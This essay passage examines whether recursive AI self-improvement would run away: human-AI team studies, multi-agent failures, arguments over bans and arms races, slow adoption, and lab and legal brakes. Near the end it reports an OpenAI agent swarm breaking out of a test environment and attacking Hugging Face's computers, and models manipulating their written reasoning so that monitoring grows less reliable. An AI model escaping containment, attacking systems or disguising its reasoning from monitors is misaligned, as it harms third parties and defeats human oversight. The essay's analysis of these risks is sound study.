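| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75 percent |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93 percent |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | All games finished by August 2026, just over half of the total |

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes earlier games that he won by finding moves the programs had missed. In one, the programs rated a line that won a pawn highest, but it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards chose a different move and won. New programs based on neural networks then removed most of these opportunities within about two years. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying in vain to win one game of the final. He took the title with two wins, one through an opponent's clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all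 his games.

The draws show that one player's skill now rarely makes a difference against an opponent with similar software. They don't prove that the people contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two excellent teams will draw whatever each member contributes. Research has no known ceiling of this kind, so people could remain useful there for longer.

### When a team beats its better member

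Experiments on other tasks gave similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much performance varies) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

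The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers tested both cases with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|--|--|--|--|
| Identifying birds | 81 percent correct | 73 percent | 90 percent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

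Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. In the bird classification task, this ability cut the person's errors nearly in half. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people too often overruled the AI when it was right.

The same researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report results for generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but the close match with the earlier result makes a large error less likely.

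These averages partly reflect how researchers set up the experiments. In over 95 percent of the systems in the first analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies from 2024 and tentatively finds that teams did better when people learned whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't.

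Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher when they worked with an AI, even a weak one, and they gained on questions the AI could not solve alone. Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. But most of this evidence compares people with and without AI, which is an easier test than whether the pair outperforms its better member working alone.

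A mixed team gains most while the person is the stronger partner. This is a serious problem for a runaway, because a loop that keeps improving the AI will eventually make the AI the stronger one. Even if the person's judgement stays valuable, relying on it will slow the loop, because each round of research must last at least as long as the person needs to judge the result.

### Networks of people and agents

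Vinge thought the internet was progressing faster than any other project on his list. He compared it to the biosphere seen as a data processor, but running a million times faster and with millions of intelligent people in it. This is also a feedback loop, because engineers use the internet to build better networks and software. People again limit the loop, because a larger network gives them more to read but doesn't make them read faster.

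AI agents loosen this limit, because a network of agents can grow by adding copies. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. They also cite simulated firms in which teams of agents were more effective than single agents. Other studies they cite found that one agent often does as well as a team of copies, and that coordination makes results worse on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

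In their own experiments, several people each had a separate agent, and the agents had to share a scarce resource. In the comparison condition, a single agent served everyone. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | Best result after changes to the team |
|--|--|--|--|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than one agent for everyone, with four or eight people |
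| Adding code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 95 |

One reason was that many agents did nothing. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. In another task, agents ordered food or booked trips for a group. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the important request, but often ordered before reading it.

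The last column of the table is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a network. Simple changes, such as a team leader who ranks jobs by value or clearer instructions for booking patients, more than closed the gap. The agents in these experiments served people with different goals, which is harder than working on one project. But agents doing AI research would also have to share a computing budget, which was the task the teams did worst on.

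Agents with a common goal can still neglect part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents built the program than when one agent did. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse than one agent.

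Teams were less safe than single agents mostly because each agent tended to stick to its own part, not because the agents lacked skill. As a result, fewer teams tested the whole program, noticed the missed patients or tried to fix the problem. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. In a loop that builds AI systems, such a gap might go unnoticed until the next system had inherited it.

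Copies of one model can also do badly as a group because they make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups of people and agents, people increasingly took the emptier road.

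Variety can help with this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine Gemini agents completed an average of 5.0 out of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number in its instructions, and to only 5.5 when they all got the same number. Giving agents different numbers did not help every model, but the result suggests that a thousand copies with identical instructions may produce far fewer than a thousand times as many ideas as one copy.

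### A first stage or a rival

Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplify human intelligence, and advances in amplification to help AI. AI companies now work in roughly this way, with researchers using models to build better models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is for people working with AI agents, so it is as much evidence for amplification as for AI that does research alone. On this view, Engelbart's loop is the first stage of Good's loop.

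But the two become rivals once the AI is better than the person at a given task. A company then gets better results by leaving the person out, as the hotel reviews show, and the faster the loop runs, the more work each hour of human judgement holds up. Genetic enhancement and implants compete with AI in a different sense, as other ways to produce a superhuman mind, and they are far behind. A child selected as an embryo today would start a research career around 2050. Embryo selection could matter if AI stalled for decades, but it could hardly keep people ahead of AI that continues to improve.

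Some people might still prefer amplification because it would leave humans in control. Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was clearly safer, but he could not. He feared it would create "a rather sinister elite", and thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than a creature with our evolutionary history of deadly competition.

How long the mixed stage lasts will depend partly on how much time people have for their contributions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet more than twenty years later Edwards, who had days for each move, could still find moves that computers missed. An AI company racing its competitors would have strong reasons to give its researchers much less time.

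## Competition, institutions and public resistance

A race between companies or countries can speed up the feedback loop. A better AI system gives its owner an edge, rivals spend more to catch up, and someone builds an even better system. But if each advance also brings more accidents, lost jobs or fear, people may respond with laws and protests that delay the next one. Competition and resistance could both grow stronger as AI improves, so the outcome depends partly on which grows faster.

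### Vinge's case against bans

Vinge wrote in 1993 that competition would keep work on superhuman machines going even if every government were in "deadly fear" of them. He thought advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected safety rules to fail for the same reason. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour unrestricted versions.

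The argument that competition would defeat a ban has two unstated premises. The competitive advantage must be large enough to outweigh the danger, and rivals must either refuse to agree on a ban or be unable to detect violations of one. These premises have held in some historical cases and failed in others.

| Technology | Edge from having it | Can rivals detect a violation? | What happened |
|--|--|--|--|
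| Biological weapons | Small | Rarely | Countries agreed a ban in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Moderate, since tests could move underground | Yes | America, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in 1963 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Often | Nine countries have them, and many others that could build them don't |
| Satellite navigation | Large | No ban to violate | America's rivals and allies built their own systems |

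Satellite navigation fits Vinge's claim best. America controlled access to GPS, so Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally for decades, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him. They have enormous military value, yet most countries do without them, partly because inspectors check civilian reactors and partly because some countries rely on an ally's weapons. But most countries that built them have kept them. This suggests that it may be easier to limit the number of competitors than to stop the leaders.

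AI would probably be hard to give up. Countries found it easier to give up chemical and biological weapons because these are unreliable and hard to control, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). AI is valuable to armies and ordinary businesses, and leading the field brings prestige instead of stigma. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives examples of restraint without a formal treaty, such as with neutron bombs, but considers a broad ban on AI unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses. Companies would lose much less from a ban on one step, such as letting AI run its own development without supervision. But if the intelligence explosion is real, that step would also give them the largest advantage.

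It is still possible to detect violations of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on monitoring AI chips, which is feasible largely because their manufacture is so complex and centralised. Better software would weaken this monitoring. If inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000 chips, ten doublings in software efficiency would let about ten chips do the work that once took 10,000. The treaty would therefore also restrict work on more efficient chips and some AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips are also spreading to smaller countries, and that researchers keep publishing ways to train a model efficiently across separate sites. Vinge's premise that nobody could enforce a ban may therefore become true later, even if it is false today.

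Agreement is the hardest condition to judge in advance. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports, as one lesson, that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. OpenAI may run into this problem. In September 2026 it asked the United States to lead global standards for self-improving AI, days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

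### When winning the race is no prize

Vinge's argument against bans also conflicts with his view that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool. If he was right about that, the first country to build one may gain nothing, because it won't control the machine.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build such a machine. If neither builds it, both score 7. If either does, there is some chance of a disaster, which both would score as 0. If there is no disaster, the country that gets the machine first scores 10 and the other scores 2. When both build, each has an even chance of being first, so each scores 6 on average if disaster is avoided.

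| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | How likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back pays |
|--|--|
| 10 percent | It never pays |
| 40 percent | More than 71 percent |
| 50 percent | More than 50 percent |
| 80 percent | More than 14 percent |

The scores are invented, but many other scores give the same pattern. When the danger is small, building is better whatever the rival does, as Vinge claims. When it is large, each country would prefer to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Governments in "deadly fear" would therefore hold back, provided that they could check on each other and both were afraid, since a government that wasn't afraid would still build.

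OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes much the same dilemma in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but that he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating this research is the right thing for the field to do collectively.

### Benford's resistive term

In a comment for Hanson's 1998 collection, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford argued that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any small group that pulled ahead of everybody else. The group would also have to protect itself from the outraged majority, and could gain physical power only by dealing with them.

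In physics, a resistive term describes a force that opposes motion, such as the drag on a falling body. Whether such a term removes an infinity depends on how quickly it grows. The table shows the effect of subtracting different kinds of resistance from the right-hand side of Moravec's equation dx/dt = x², with x starting at 1.

| Resistance | Result |
|--|--|
| None | Infinite after 1 unit of time |
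| 0.5x | Infinite after 1.39 units |
| 0.9x | Infinite after 2.56 units |
| 0.01x³ | Levels off at 100 |

Resistance proportional to ability only delays this runaway, unless it is strong enough to prevent growth from the start. The x³ term stops the runaway because it eventually outgrows the feedback. Even with that term, the percentage growth rate rises about 25-fold before it falls. Benford is right that real resistance will prevent a literal infinity, but a very fast and disruptive rise could still come first.

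Michael Nielsen, a physicist who replied to him on the email list, pointed out that interruptions may be only temporary. He found a more useful idea elsewhere in the comment, that a small group might change quickly while society as a whole takes much longer. If so, claims about how fast the group changes and how fast society changes need separate arguments.

### Slow adoption

The best-known modern case for slow change is about society as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will be unimportant.

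Inventing new methods, developing products from them and spreading those products through the economy are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. If a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread, making invention instantaneous brings the full effect forward by only two years.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors into old buildings. They had to redesign the whole layout around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

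Learning from the real world also takes time. A program can master chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took over two decades because a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many uses of AI to resemble the cars. Much of what companies know is also unwritten, so models can't read it. And nobody can quickly test large numbers of economic policies on a real country.

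Early adoption figures support them. Narayanan cites 2024 estimates that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures predate agents that could do hours of work alone, but the more recent survey of executives mentioned earlier suggests that the lag continued into 2026.

Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI very quickly. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their users benefit. He also worries about a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists are getting more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, is slowing down. AI could make this worse if researchers who use the same few models end up with similar ideas.

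### From fixed limits to reform

The 2025 essay treats the idea of a superintelligence that escapes all these limits as incoherent, and predicts that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take self-improvement more seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the bottlenecks that follow it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change.

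Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. One assumes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Unlike either group, Kapoor and colleagues see this delay as a problem to work on, because computer simulations might replace some tests and regulators might change their procedures.

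This makes their position more realistic, but it also makes slow adoption less plausible as a permanent brake. If institutions can reform, a bottleneck that holds back AI in 2026 may be gone by 2036, and AI may help to remove it. Each industry would still need its own reforms, and these would take time.

### A loop that doesn't wait for customers

An intelligence explosion could start before most of society had adopted the AI driving it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents working on better AI. Each laboratory invents the tools and is the first to use them, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to change. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company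 added to its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*), whereas factories took decades to make a comparable change.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply. They wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use in the world. This is convincing for benefits, since a newly discovered drug cures no one until it has been tested. It has become much less convincing for risks, because AI can now do harm without any customer adopting it. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

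*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the laboratories also need governments to permit their systems and customers to adopt them, however fast they develop models. If adoption is slow, they will eventually have less revenue to buy chips, unless investors keep making up the difference. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. New shareholders might also push a company to go faster.

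Most of these brakes are too slow to stop a software loop that runs on chips the company already has. A brake would have to work within weeks, and the main ones that could are the staff, the law and the company's own decision to stop.

Staff at AI companies could slow the feedback loop by refusing to continue the work. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), a commentary by a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, says that in September 2026 some people at one AI company posted gloomy messages about human extinction and a researcher at Anthropic resigned. But the more research AI does, the less a company needs the people who might refuse, so refusals would do less to slow the loop.

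### Law and public opinion

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Butterick reports that by September 2026, opinion pieces in major American newspapers were calling for action. Opponents have been most effective where a company needs local permission, as with the cancelled data centres mentioned earlier, but a laboratory doesn't need planning permission to let its agents run more experiments.

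New laws could give outsiders more access to the laboratories. OpenAI supports several, including two California bills that had passed the legislature by September 2026, its head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). One would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set standards for AI auditors. These measures could reveal a dangerous development sooner, but auditors would still need somebody with the power to stop it.

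OpenAI has been less keen to give the American government that power. Under its June 2026 blueprint, a federal agency would have to evaluate the most capable models but would not "approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. The same month, according to The Decoder, Anthropic called for the option to pause, and OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development. By September Pachocki wanted widely mandated safety standards for continued development that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

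Narayanan also sees a role for regulation here, although he doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. He thinks it is more important and practical to regulate AI development that runs without people than to regulate models above a certain size. People still have to connect the tasks that AI can do, and he considers this bottleneck useful because it gives them chances to keep control. A regulator could require such checkpoints, but verifying them would be harder than counting chips, because the records would look much the same whether a person understood the work or approved everything after a glance.

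### The laboratories' own conditions

The companies have stated conditions under which they would slow their own work. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. He also says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* adds that the decision must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

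These conditions are hard to test from outside because the company that decides whether a risk is acceptable also falls behind its competitors if it stops. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company says its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. Within weeks, however, it was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The pause is some evidence against Vinge's view that no competitor will hold back, though a short pause is much easier than a long one.

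The time people need to check results could become a stronger brake. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If checking takes a tenth as long as producing, the researchers can check three days of output in about a third of a day. With ten times as much output, they would need three days to check each day's output. They would have to let AI do most of the checking or make the agents wait.

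Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A company that insisted on understanding each model before building the next would therefore slow down as its models improved. This resistance could outgrow the feedback, but only if every leading company accepted it.

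OpenAI now proposes something similar for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the first check would be how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.
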